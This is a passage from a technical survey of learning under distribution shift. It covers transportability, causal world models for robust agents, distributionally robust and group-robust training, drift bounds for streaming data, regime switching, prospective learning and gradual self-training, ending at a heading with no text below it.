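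The same is true in the lab example, where the pooled weight on the reading is 1/(1 + the average of v). The weight is 0.95 for two labs with v = 0.001 and v = 0.1, even though these values differ by a factor of 100, and 0.01 for two identical labs with v = 100.

Zheng and Teng also give theorems that bound how often an estimate misses the true labelling rule. In the first theorem, the bound shrinks as α grows, where α is the maximum amount by which any two environments may differ. Identical environments satisfy this limit for every α, so even at the largest α allowed, the theorem gives them the same small bound as environments that do differ. The theorem as stated therefore cannot show that shift helps.

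Ordinary training is still safer when it includes data from places where the misleading correlation is weak or absent. Following this advice requires some idea of which correlation is misleading, and Zheng and Teng acknowledge that the degree of shift is usually unknown.

### Transportability

When people already know the causal structure, from medicine or engineering, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability addresses what they may carry over to a new place. It starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and adds a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. A variable without a marker has the same mechanism in both.

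Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions, then tries to rewrite the wanted quantity in terms of things that the available data can supply. Suppose a trial in one town measured how a treatment x affects recovery y, and the second town differs only in its distribution of ages z. Writing P for the first town, Q for the second, and do(x) for giving everybody the treatment, the result is

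Q(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z)·Q(z).

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from the new town's population register. If the treatment cures 80% of the young and 40% of the old, the expected recovery rate is 60% in a town where half the people are old and 72% in a town where a fifth are old.

The correct formula depends on the diagram, and can differ even when the data on z are the same. Suppose z is reading speed, which declines with age but has no effect on recovery, and the towns differ only in how much people practise reading. The trial's overall result then carries over unchanged, and reweighting by reading speed would introduce an error.

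In the lab example, if the marker is on the reading, P(Y|X1) carries over but P(Y|X1,X2) does not. If it is on exposure alone, both carry over, so a town with unusual exposure but the same lab can keep the fitted rule and its error of 0.09. Knowing where the marker belongs can therefore avoid the extra error of relying on exposure alone.

When no formula exists, two models can fit the diagram and all the available data but give different answers for the target. The user then needs another measurement or assumption. The diagram is the weak point, since leaving a marker off part of it assumes that nothing changed there. Chen, Si and colleagues object that explicit causal assumptions are often too restrictive and, because of unobserved confounders, hard to verify.

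### Must a robust agent know the causes?

Transportability shows what a learner can do with causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a learner needs such knowledge to handle a large enough set of shifts.

Their agent sees some of the variables in its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem has these premises:

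- A causal network describes the environment and includes all common causes, whether or not the agent can see them.
- The decision does not affect the environment, as when a model makes a prediction.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so adapting is a real task.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
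- The agent knows which shift has occurred.

For almost all such problems, the agent's policies under these shifts then determine the causal network over every variable that influences the utility. The network is exact if the policies are optimal. If they have a small regret δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the network may omit weak causal links.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a patient is ill, and 80% of patients are. If an intervention cures each patient with probability q, the share of ill patients becomes 0.8(1 − q), so an optimal agent switches its guess from "ill" to "healthy" at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only the guesses can work backwards from 0.375 to 80%. Repeating this while fixing another variable shows whether that variable affects the illness, and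 by how much.

Saying that an agent has "learned a causal model" therefore means that its policies contain the causal information, however the agent works internally. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Labelled data from a single source generally fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". If the causal direction cannot be determined from the data, no algorithm can use them to produce an agent that handles every intervention on X and Y, because the direction could then be inferred from the agent's policies.

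The exposure-only rule has a stable error, but it is not a counterexample because its error at the training lab is 0.91 higher than the best rule's, which is a large regret. Achieving low regret at every lab requires adjusting the weight on the reading to suit v, which requires knowing how the reading is produced.

Few real systems have to handle as many shifts as the fourth premise requires. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would require less causal knowledge, so an agent might cope with the changes it meets and know little else. The second premise seems less important, because *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

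Some shifts do not fit the framework easily. Richens and Everitt mention selection bias and changes in the set of variables. The referral centre from the previous section is a case of selection, because it received patients according to their test results. The test works exactly as before, but among the centre's patients it is positive for 97% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, compared with 90% and 20% at the first clinic.

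## Assuming that the new distribution lies in a known set

A causal diagram states which mechanisms may change. A looser kind of assumption states only a set of distributions, 𝒰, and claims that the target is one of them. The learner then chooses the rule whose worst risk over that set is smallest:

minimise over f: max R_Q(f), over all Q in 𝒰.

This approach is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on the newsvendor problem, where a seller must decide how much to stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

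If the target lies in the set, its risk can't exceed the worst risk over the set. That holds without any data from the target, so the method suits domain generalization. If the target lies outside the set, there is no guarantee. Scarf's kind of set turned out to be too generous, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Later work mostly uses one of these:

| Set | Changes it admits | Changes it excludes |
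|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball | Any reweighting of source cases, up to a limit | Cases that the source never produces |
| Mixtures of known groups | Any change in the sizes of the groups | New groups, and changes inside a group |
| Wasserstein ball | Any movement of cases, up to an average distance | Large movements of many cases |
| Known transformations | Listed alterations of the input | Unlisted alterations, and any that change the right label |

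### Reweighting single cases

An f-divergence measures how uneven the weights w = Q/P are that turn the source P into the target Q. It is the source average E_P[φ(w)] for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. The Pearson divergence uses φ(w) = (w − 1)², and the Kullback-Leibler divergence φ(w) = w·log w. The ball of radius δ contains every Q whose divergence from the source is at most δ. In the earlier example of a hospital where 5% of patients are old and a town where half the people are, the weights are 10 for old people and 0.53 for everyone else, which gives a Pearson divergence of 4.26.

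With either divergence, the overlap condition from importance weighting still applies, so however large δ is, no distribution in the ball can produce a case that the source never produces. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises these balls because this restriction excludes too many relevant distributions.

There is a second problem, which is specific to classification. Under the simple loss, the worst distribution in the ball puts as much extra weight as possible on the cases that the rule gets wrong. For the Pearson divergence, a rule with source risk R then has a worst risk of

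R + √(δ·R(1 − R)),

until this reaches 1. Take the clinic with δ = 0.5. "Everybody is healthy" goes from 0.10 to 0.31, and "follow the test" goes from 0.19 to 0.47. The order stays the same, and it stays the same for every other δ until a worst risk reaches 1. So the robust choice is the rule that ordinary training would have picked anyway.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for f-divergence balls in general. In practice, training replaces the simple loss with a smooth substitute, but they show that this offers no escape. With unlimited data and an unrestricted hypothesis class, robust training on the usual substitutes has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source. With limited data and a restricted class, any solution it settles on is also a stationary point of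 ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to outliers. (In regression, where training and testing can use the same loss, the steeper loss may bring real robustness.)

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to letting every case have its own weight, because the worst distribution is then always one with more of whatever the rule gets wrong. Their remedy is to make the weights of all cases in a group rise or fall by the same factor. They require the user to supply the groups from knowledge of what might change, and do not try to infer them from the data.

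### Mixtures of known groups

Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of younger patients, who make up 95% of the source population, and on 40% of older patients, who make up the rest. Its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If only the proportions change, the same model has an error of 21% in a town where the two groups are equal in size, and 40% in one where every patient is older.

The risk on any mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk. Group DRO therefore minimises the largest group risk, which doesn't require guessing the new proportions. Suppose a second model is wrong on 6% of younger patients and 10% of old ones. Its average error on the source is 6.2%, higher than the first model's, so ordinary training selects the first model. Group DRO selects the second, because its worst group risk is 10%,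 compared with 40% for the first. The second model has the lower average error wherever old patients make up more than about 12% of the total.

The choice of groups is an assumption about the shift. In the clinic, grouping patients by diagnosis allows exactly the label shifts. "Follow the test" is wrong on 10% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, while "everybody is healthy" is wrong on all of the ill, so group DRO picks "follow the test". Grouping patients by test result allows exactly the covariate shifts. "Follow the test" is then wrong on 2/3 of the patients who test positive and "everybody is healthy" on only 1/3 of them, so group DRO picks "everybody is healthy". Group DRO therefore doesn't resolve the earlier dilemma about this clinic, because choosing the groups still requires knowing which kind of shift to expect.

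Hu and colleagues compared the approaches on eight datasets, using linear models and treating each label as a group. On census data about incomes, ordinary training had an error of 15.3%, and its worst error over the allowed label shifts was 30.4%. Training with a free weight for each case produced practically the same classifier, with errors of 15.4% and 30.4%. Training with grouped weights raised the ordinary error to 18.7% but lowered the worst error to 19.1%. On a set of satellite images, however, grouped weights raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst error unchanged.

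### Group-robust training of neural networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known experiments with group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used three datasets in which an attribute is correlated with the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions.

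Each combination of label and attribute forms a group. The training algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network to reduce the weighted loss. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for new cases.

At first this barely worked, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly. The training loss then vanishes in all groups, so there is no loss left to reduce in the worst group. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both had an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group of test images, although both were right on nearly 95% overall. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights heavily or by stopping training early. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to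 37.8%.

They then tuned each method more widely and added a comparison that draws equally often from every group. The worst-group accuracies were:

| | Ordinary training | Equal draws from groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

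Drawing equally from each group already gave most of the improvement on the two image datasets. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested an even cruder method, which discards training data until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images. Averaged over the same three datasets and a fourth of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.8% for discarding data and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's higher average is due entirely to MultiNLI, where it led by 9 points. On the other three datasets, discarding data did slightly better on average, 82.2% against 81.3%.

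Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models. When they chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO dropped by 14.9 points and fell below ordinary training with models chosen using group labels. Tuning probably explains some of the disagreement between papers. Ordinary training scored 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues', so beating a baseline published in another paper is weak evidence that a new method is better.

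More recent work has not settled which method is best. Deep feature reweighting, a popular alternative, retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced set. In the comparison in *SAGE* (2026), its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group is 92.9%, against 89.9% for group DRO, but on the worst CelebA group it is 88.3%, against 88.9%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected more than last-layer retraining, but took longer. On one artificial dataset, nearly all minority cases had been classified wrongly; group DRO got about half of them right, but lost some accuracy on the majority. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that networks trained with group DRO still sorted images by background internally. It claims that a method that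 penalises this directly achieves the best worst-group results on all its datasets.

The harder problem is obtaining the groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that it is unclear where group labels would come from, that a handful of examples represents a small group poorly, and that having several misleading features makes the groups even smaller. Five yes-or-no attributes and two labels already produce 64 groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) replaces the plain set of mixtures with a layered one. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) looks for the groups in the data, and its tests still include Waterbirds and CelebA.

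Training without groups seems to help less. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a method that minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted share of cases, regardless of group. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points between runs. The gain is larger than one would expect from Hu and colleagues' theorems, though a network that stops short of the ideal solution can do better or worse than that solution.

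### Moving the inputs

Unlike reweighting, a Wasserstein ball allows for inputs that the source could not have produced. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the cases of the first must be moved to obtain the second. If a laboratory's new machine reads 0.2 units higher than the old one for every patient, the distance between the old and new distributions of readings is 0.2, even if none of the new readings ever occurred on the old machine.

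But a ball of radius 0.2 contains many distributions besides the one that machine produces, including one in which the readings of one patient in ten move by 2 units and the rest stay the same. Suppose a tenth of the patients have readings between 0.2 and 2 units below a rule's single cut-off, and the rule classifies them correctly. The new machine does not change their classifications, but the ball contains a distribution in which the rule gets all of them wrong. A learner that prepares for the whole ball gives up accuracy to guard against changes that no machine would cause.

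These balls are better suited to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to cause an error. Hu and colleagues note that the balls can protect classifiers against them. An attacker does look for the cases nearest the cut-off. Zhao cautions that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply.

If we know the possible changes, it is better to define the set by listing them. For example, the set could contain every distribution produced by adding the same constant, between −0.2 and 0.2, to every reading. This set includes the new machine and excludes the strange cases. Anchor regression used a set of this kind, whose size was the range of the laboratories' biases.

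Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, extend the idea to images. They assume that a function G turns an underlying input x into its version G(x,e) in environment e, and that the probability of each label given the input is unaffected by this change. For slides of tissue, e might be a hospital's way of staining them. They then look for a predictor with

f(G(x,e)) = f(x) for every environment e.

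Such a predictor has the same risk in every environment, so we only need to minimise the ordinary risk, without searching for the worst environment.

Nobody can write down a formula for stains, so Robey and colleagues learn G from the training environments. G is a network that splits each image into content and style, then recombines the content with a random style. Training penalizes the classifier whenever its predictions for the original and restyled images differ, and increases the penalty until the difference is below a set margin.

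On images of possibly cancerous cells from different hospitals, the method raised accuracy at an unseen hospital from 73.3% to 94.8%. On aerial photographs labelled by land use, it raised accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.3%. The paper attributes the first result to the learned function's ability to vary colour and brightness, which account for much of the difference between those hospitals' images. The method also did well on the coloured digits from the previous section, even though colour there depends on the label, which violates the method's assumption. In the environment where colour is misleading, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 63.5% because the learned function turned red digits green, making colour useless to the classifier.

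A transformation can also change the right answer. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down gives a 9, and a predictor that ignores rotation can't tell the two apart. A function learned from five hospitals covers a sixth hospital's stain only if that stain resembles those used at the five. Robey and colleagues accept that a learned function will miss part of the variation in unseen environments.

### How large the set should be

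Source data can't determine the radius of the ball, because the first clinic's records would be the same whether the second clinic was nearly identical or completely different.

Some methods do compute a radius from the data, but they do so to allow for sampling error rather than distribution shift. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that a properly calibrated Wasserstein ball around a sample is a confidence set for the distribution that produced it. Kuhn and colleagues describe how this radius can shrink to zero as the data accumulate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that the method with a radius of zero is ordinary averaging over the sample. A hospital that set its radius this way from ten million records would therefore have almost no protection if its model were used in a different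 town.

If the radius is too small, robust training can pick the worse model for the new distribution. In the example with younger and old patients, a Pearson ball of radius 0.05 that reweights only the two age groups admits any share of old patients up to about 10%. Within that range, the first model's worst error is 5.8% and the second model's is 6.4%, so robust training picks the first. In the town where half the patients are old, the first model's error is 21% and the second model's is 8%. The guarantee of 5.8% holds for every distribution in the set, but the town's distribution is outside it.

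A set that is too large doesn't help either. If it contains both the source and a copy with every label flipped, no model has a lower worst risk than the coin toss from the earlier example. The clinic's Pearson ball, when each case can be weighted freely, includes the flipped labels only once its radius reaches about 51. But it is useless from a radius of about 1.8, because the coin toss then has a lower worst risk than any of the clinic's four rules.

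Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting δ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the source data to measure how much ordinary accuracy falls with each increase in robustness. For the two models above, the loss is 2.3 percentage points at the first hospital. Whether the added robustness is worth that loss depends on how likely a town full of old people is. The hospital's records don't contain that probability, but a population register might. Records from twenty other towns would help too, if the next town is no more unusual than those twenty. If the target is the source at a later date, a limit on how much the distribution can change per month would also give a radius.

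## Assuming that change over time is slow, rare or predictable

A limit on how much a distribution can change per month sets the radius of a ball of possible future distributions. When cases arrive in a stream and their labels arrive later, the limit also determines how much past data is worth keeping and how accurate a learner can become.

### A sliding window under slow change

Suppose one labelled case arrives at each step, independently of the others, and no rule's risk changes by more than Δ from one step to the next. The learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on the latest w cases. Two things can mislead it. A sample of w cases gives each rule's risk only up to a sampling error of order √(d/w), where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. And the oldest cases in the window come from a distribution about w steps back, so the risks in the window can differ from today's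 by up to about wΔ. The total error is therefore of order

√(d/w) + wΔ.

A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. The two are equal when w³ = d/Δ², so the best window is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, leaving out constant factors:

| Window w | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
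| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A hospital in this position gains nothing from records older than its last thousand or so patients. Halving the error requires a Δ eight times smaller. Since Δ is the change per case, a hospital that sees ten times as many patients a month has a tenth of the Δ and an error about 2.2 times smaller. If the labels, here the diagnoses, arrive 2,000 patients late, every record in the window is that much older, which can add another 0.2 to the error.

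Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this line of work to Helmbold and Long (1991) and Bartlett (1992), who introduced the assumption of a known limit Δ on how much the distribution changes per step. Later work achieved an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3) and showed that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But all these methods choose the window before seeing the data, so the user has to know Δ.

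Mazzetto and Upfal removed that requirement. Their method starts with a window of one case. At each stage, it compares every rule's error rate on the current window, the latest r cases, with its error rate on the latest 2r. The method doubles the window if no rule's two rates differ by more than sampling error might explain. Otherwise, the distribution must have changed within the last 2r cases, and the method stops. It never estimates Δ, which would often be impossible with a single case from each distribution.

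The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, apart from a negligible extra term. But the constant is large. The proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, so for d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001 the guaranteed upper bound on the error is above 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem describes how the error scales, and a hospital couldn't get a usable number from it.

The method can also do better than (dΔ)^(1/3) when old data still resemble the present. If nothing has changed, the window grows to cover nearly the whole record. Mazzetto and Upfal also describe a distribution that changes by Δ at every step but only goes back and forth, because two tiny groups of inputs take turns having their labels reversed. No past distribution is more than Δ away from the present one, so the method can use all the data. For Δ = 0.0001, its error is of order 0.0001 plus a sampling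 error that shrinks as the record grows, whereas a window chosen from Δ alone only guarantees an error of about 0.05.

The learner does not have to know Δ, but its error still depends on how much the distribution really drifted, which remains unknown. The guarantee is also for the distribution of the latest case, so extending it to next month's patients requires assuming a limit on next month's change. The method can also be hard to compute, because finding the rule whose two error rates differ most amounts to finding the best rule for a dataset with half its labels flipped, which is intractable for many hypothesis classes. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) addresses another weakness, the use of a worst-case value for the sampling error, by calculating that error from the data. It does this in a simpler setting, where the learner only estimates how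 frequent each outcome is.

### A budget for total change

A limit on every single step rules out even one sudden jump. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the sum of the changes instead. In their setting, a decision maker chooses an action at each step, such as the parameters of a model, and pays a cost that depends on the action and the moment. If f_t is the cost function at step t, the variation budget V_T is a ceiling on

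Σ max |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)|,

where the maximum runs over all actions x and the sum over the steps from 2 to T. They compare the decision maker's total cost with that of somebody who always knows the best action of the moment. The difference is the regret. (A good deal of other work uses an easier yardstick, the best single action for the whole period.)

Their method takes an algorithm designed for that easier yardstick and restarts it every b steps. Within a batch of b steps, a standard algorithm has a regret of order √b against the batch's best fixed action, so T/b batches contribute T/√b. The best fixed actions are themselves worse than the best moving ones, by at most 2bV_T in total. Balancing the two terms gives b of order (T/V_T)^(2/3) and a regret of order

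V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Dividing this by T gives a loss per step of order (V_T/T)^(1/3). This is the same cube root as in the window trade-off, with the average change per step in place of Δ. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method achieves a better order when the costs are convex and the decision maker observes noisy slopes of the cost function.

The loss per step approaches zero as T grows if V_T grows more slowly than T. If V_T = √T, the loss per step falls from about 0.1 after a million steps to about 0.01 after a trillion. If V_T = 0.001·T, it is about 0.1 at both points.

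A simple example shows why no method can avoid this. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day whether option A has a loss of 0 and option B a loss of 0.01, or the reverse. The losses change by at most 0.01 a day, so the budget is at most 0.01·T. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every method's loss averages 0.005 a day more than that of someone who knows each toss in advance. If change continues indefinitely at the same average rate, the learner never catches up, though its error may stop falling at a tolerable level.

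Budgets that grow more slowly than T allow a single large jump, occasional jumps that become rarer, and changes that never stop but get smaller, for example in proportion to 1/√t. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) uses a finer measure that gives less weight to changes confined to a short period or a small part of the action space. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) limits the change in the slopes of the cost functions rather than in their values, but still assumes that the average change per step goes to zero.

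### Rare jumps and returning regimes

The same total amount of change does less harm when it comes in rare jumps than when it comes as steady drift. Suppose the distribution stays constant for 10,000 cases, changes completely, then stays constant for another 10,000. The average change per case is 0.0001, as in the table above, but the learner can use every case since the last jump. Its error is large just after a jump and falls as √(d/w), where w is the number of cases since the jump. The average error is 2√(d/10,000), or about 0.06 for d = 10, compared with 0.20 under steady drift. Mazzetto and Upfal's method works without knowing when the jumps happened, because the cases since the last jump are one of the windows it competes with.

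Discarding everything from before an abrupt change is wasteful if the old conditions come back. A hospital that did this would have to relearn every December what it already knew about its winter patients. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, discuss this problem for agents that adapt through a stored record of their experience while their parameters stay fixed. When conditions change, part of the record goes stale and can mislead the agent, but it can become useful again if the earlier conditions return. Run and Ding argue that the agent therefore has to judge which parts of its record still apply, and that average test performance doesn't show whether it can. Older methods that detect change points or gradually discount past data can discard what is stale, but they don't recover it when the earlier conditions return.

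Models of regime switching assume that there are only a few sets of conditions and that chance moves the world between them. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, has two regimes, calm and crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share π′ of the future, a model's risk changes by

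(π′ − π) × (risk in crises − risk in calm).

This is the same calculation as for group sizes in the previous section, with periods of time as the groups. The change is zero if the shares match or if the model performs equally well in both regimes.

A model trained only in calm periods has a worse problem, because it can't use calm data to tell apart two possible crises that need opposite predictions. If crises make up a share p of the future, the model can't guarantee an avoidable risk below p/2. Poudel proves a lower bound of this kind, which does not shrink with more calm data.

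Poudel then tested a measure of mismatch on 25 years of prices from ten stock indices, training on eight years at a time and evaluating on the next two. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in risk when it was calculated using the share of crisis days that followed. The correlation fell to 0.084, indistinguishable from zero, when only the training years were used.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because much of the correlation was built in. The change in risk is by construction the difference in crisis shares multiplied by another factor, and the measure contains the same difference. The second figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training-only version uses the probability that a calm day turns into a crisis day, which isn't the share of crisis days over two years. For example, if that probability is 1% and a crisis day turns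 calm with probability 3%, crises take up 25% of days in the long run.

A better forecast might therefore do better, but Poudel identifies a shortage of data for making one. With these probabilities, eight years of trading contain about 2,000 days but only about 15 crises. Poudel's bound treats those days as roughly eight independent observations.

### Change that follows a pattern

Some change is fast, large and endless, but easy to predict. Suppose the right label is 1 on odd-numbered days and 0 on even-numbered days. A learner that predicts the majority label of the last 30 days always gets a tie, so it is right half the time. With a 31-day window it is always wrong, because 16 of the 31 days have yesterday's label, and today's label is the opposite. A rule that checks whether the day's number is odd is always right.

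An alternating distribution changes as much as it can at every step, so its total change grows in proportion to time. Learning is impossible in the worst case under a budget that large, but an alternating sequence is much easier than the worst case. Besbes and colleagues note that work on Kalman filters, which track a moving quantity through noise, also usually deals with budgets that grow in proportion to time. These filters handle the change by modelling how the quantity moves.

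De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general framework in *Prospective Learning*. Their learner returns a sequence of rules, one for each future time, and they judge it by its average loss over the entire future. In a noisy version of the example, the label is 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. Any single rule used on all days has a risk of 0.5. A learner that keeps separate rules for odd and even days approaches a risk of 0.2, the lowest possible. It needs more data if it isn't given in advance how the two kinds of day are related or how often the distribution changes.

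In practice, De Silva and colleagues give a neural network the time as an additional input and train it in the ordinary way. Their main theorem gives conditions under which such a learner approaches the best achievable risk, if the data-generating process belongs to some finite family. First, the hypothesis classes, which may grow with the data, must come to contain sequences of rules close to the best sequence. Second, the average loss on past data must approach the average future loss at a rate known beforehand, for all sequences in a class at once.

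The second condition contains the assumption about change. "The labels alternate forever" and "the labels alternate until New Year and then stop" fit the same record up to December, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. A class that contains both sequences violates the condition, because the past average doesn't help predict which will do well. Someone has to exclude the second sequence, using knowledge of what causes the alternation.

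Even a well-understood process may be predictable only for a while. In another of the paper's examples, each day's label repeats the previous one with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches. Today's label predicts tomorrow's with an error of 10%, but the error ten days ahead is about 45%, and the best average risk over an infinite future is 0.5. If each day's loss is weighted 10% less than the previous day's, the best risk is 0.357.

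In experiments with digits and small photographs, De Silva and colleagues cycled through four labelling tasks in a fixed order, switching every 10 steps. A network that took time as an input approached the lowest possible risk, while three methods that ignore time did far worse. The test put two of those methods at a disadvantage, because they normally keep updating as data come in, but the test froze their current rule and applied it to all future steps. The time input consisted of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 steps and so on, which suits a repeating cycle very well. Feeding the time in next to the photograph instead of at a later layer raised the risk by almost 0.2.

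De Silva and colleagues built their own tasks because change in the usual benchmarks isn't predictable. They say it isn't yet known in which real applications their approach will outperform others. The approach goes back to a 2022 position paper by the Future Learning Collective, also called *Prospective Learning*, which conjectured that some sequences of tasks can be learned only this way. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) adds a version based on decision trees and reports preliminary results.

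### Gradual shift without labels

All of these methods need labels to keep arriving. If only unlabelled inputs arrive after training, slow change can still make learning possible, because a model that is accurate today will still classify most of tomorrow's inputs correctly and so can supply the labels itself.

Suppose a lab's readings lie between 0 and 1 for healthy patients and between 3 and 4 for ill ones, and the model's cut-off is 2. Every month all readings rise by 0.5. After six months the healthy readings are between 3 and 4, so the old cut-off calls everybody ill. The learner can't correct the cut-off from that month's readings alone, because the old model labels them all "ill". After the first month, however, the cut-off of 2 still classifies everybody correctly. The learner can use those predictions as labels and refit, which moves the cut-off to 2.5, the middle of the new gap.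 Repeating this every month brings the cut-off to 5 after six months without misclassifying anybody.

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) tests gradual self-training on American high school yearbook portraits, where the task is to tell male from female students. A model trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was right on 98% of other portraits from those years but only 75% of those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training on the 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between, in chronological order, raised it to 84%.

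Kumar and colleagues assume that the label frequencies stay fixed and that, at every step, some linear classifier separates the classes well, with a margin around its boundary. They also assume that every case moves by less than this margin between steps. This last condition can fail even when the overall distribution changes slowly. If the lab replaces its machines one at a time, for example, the readings from each replaced machine jump. Gradual self-training did not help in an experiment of this type, where the researchers gradually mixed in more images from the target.

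Refitting also needs a constraint that forces the model to change, because a model already fits its own predictions perfectly and can otherwise stay as it is, even with unlimited data. A penalty on large weights, which is a form of regularisation, pushes the new boundary towards the middle of the gap. Removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits, and from 88% to 46% on a set of slowly rotating digits.

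Mistakes accumulate because each model learns from the mistakes of the last. Let L be the loss before a step, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which it is never below the error rate. If the shift per step is a share s of the margin, the loss after the step is at most

2L/(1 − s) + α + sampling error,

where α is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could have on the new data. The factor in front of L is at least 2 however small the shift is, so the bound grows exponentially. Starting from a loss of 0.01, with unlimited unlabelled data and tiny shifts, it gives 0.64 after five steps and exceeds 1 after six. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which this kind of growth really happens. There a loss of 0.01 reaches at least 0.32 after twelve steps.

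Real data seem to be kinder, as the 84% suggests, and later work looked for a tighter bound. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, bound the target loss after T steps, with n unlabelled cases in each, by

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where ε₀ is the source loss and Δ is now the average Wasserstein distance between consecutive distributions. The bound adds up the steps instead of multiplying them. One of its sampling terms grows with T and another shrinks, so it implies a best number of steps, and experiments on digits, portraits and forest data showed such an optimum. The product TΔ is the length of the path from source to target, so intermediate data should follow as direct a route as possible.

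The new bound is tighter, but it can't show that adapting the model beats doing nothing. Wang and colleagues first prove that any fixed classifier's loss changes by at most a constant times the distance between two distributions. Applied to the source model, that result already gives ε₀ plus a term of order TΔ without self-training. The new bound is also too large to be useful where the source model has become worthless, as in the lab example. The exponential bound does cover that example, because it guarantees that the loss stays at zero if it starts at zero, unlabelled data are unlimited and a classifier with zero loss exists at every step.

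### When the model causes the change

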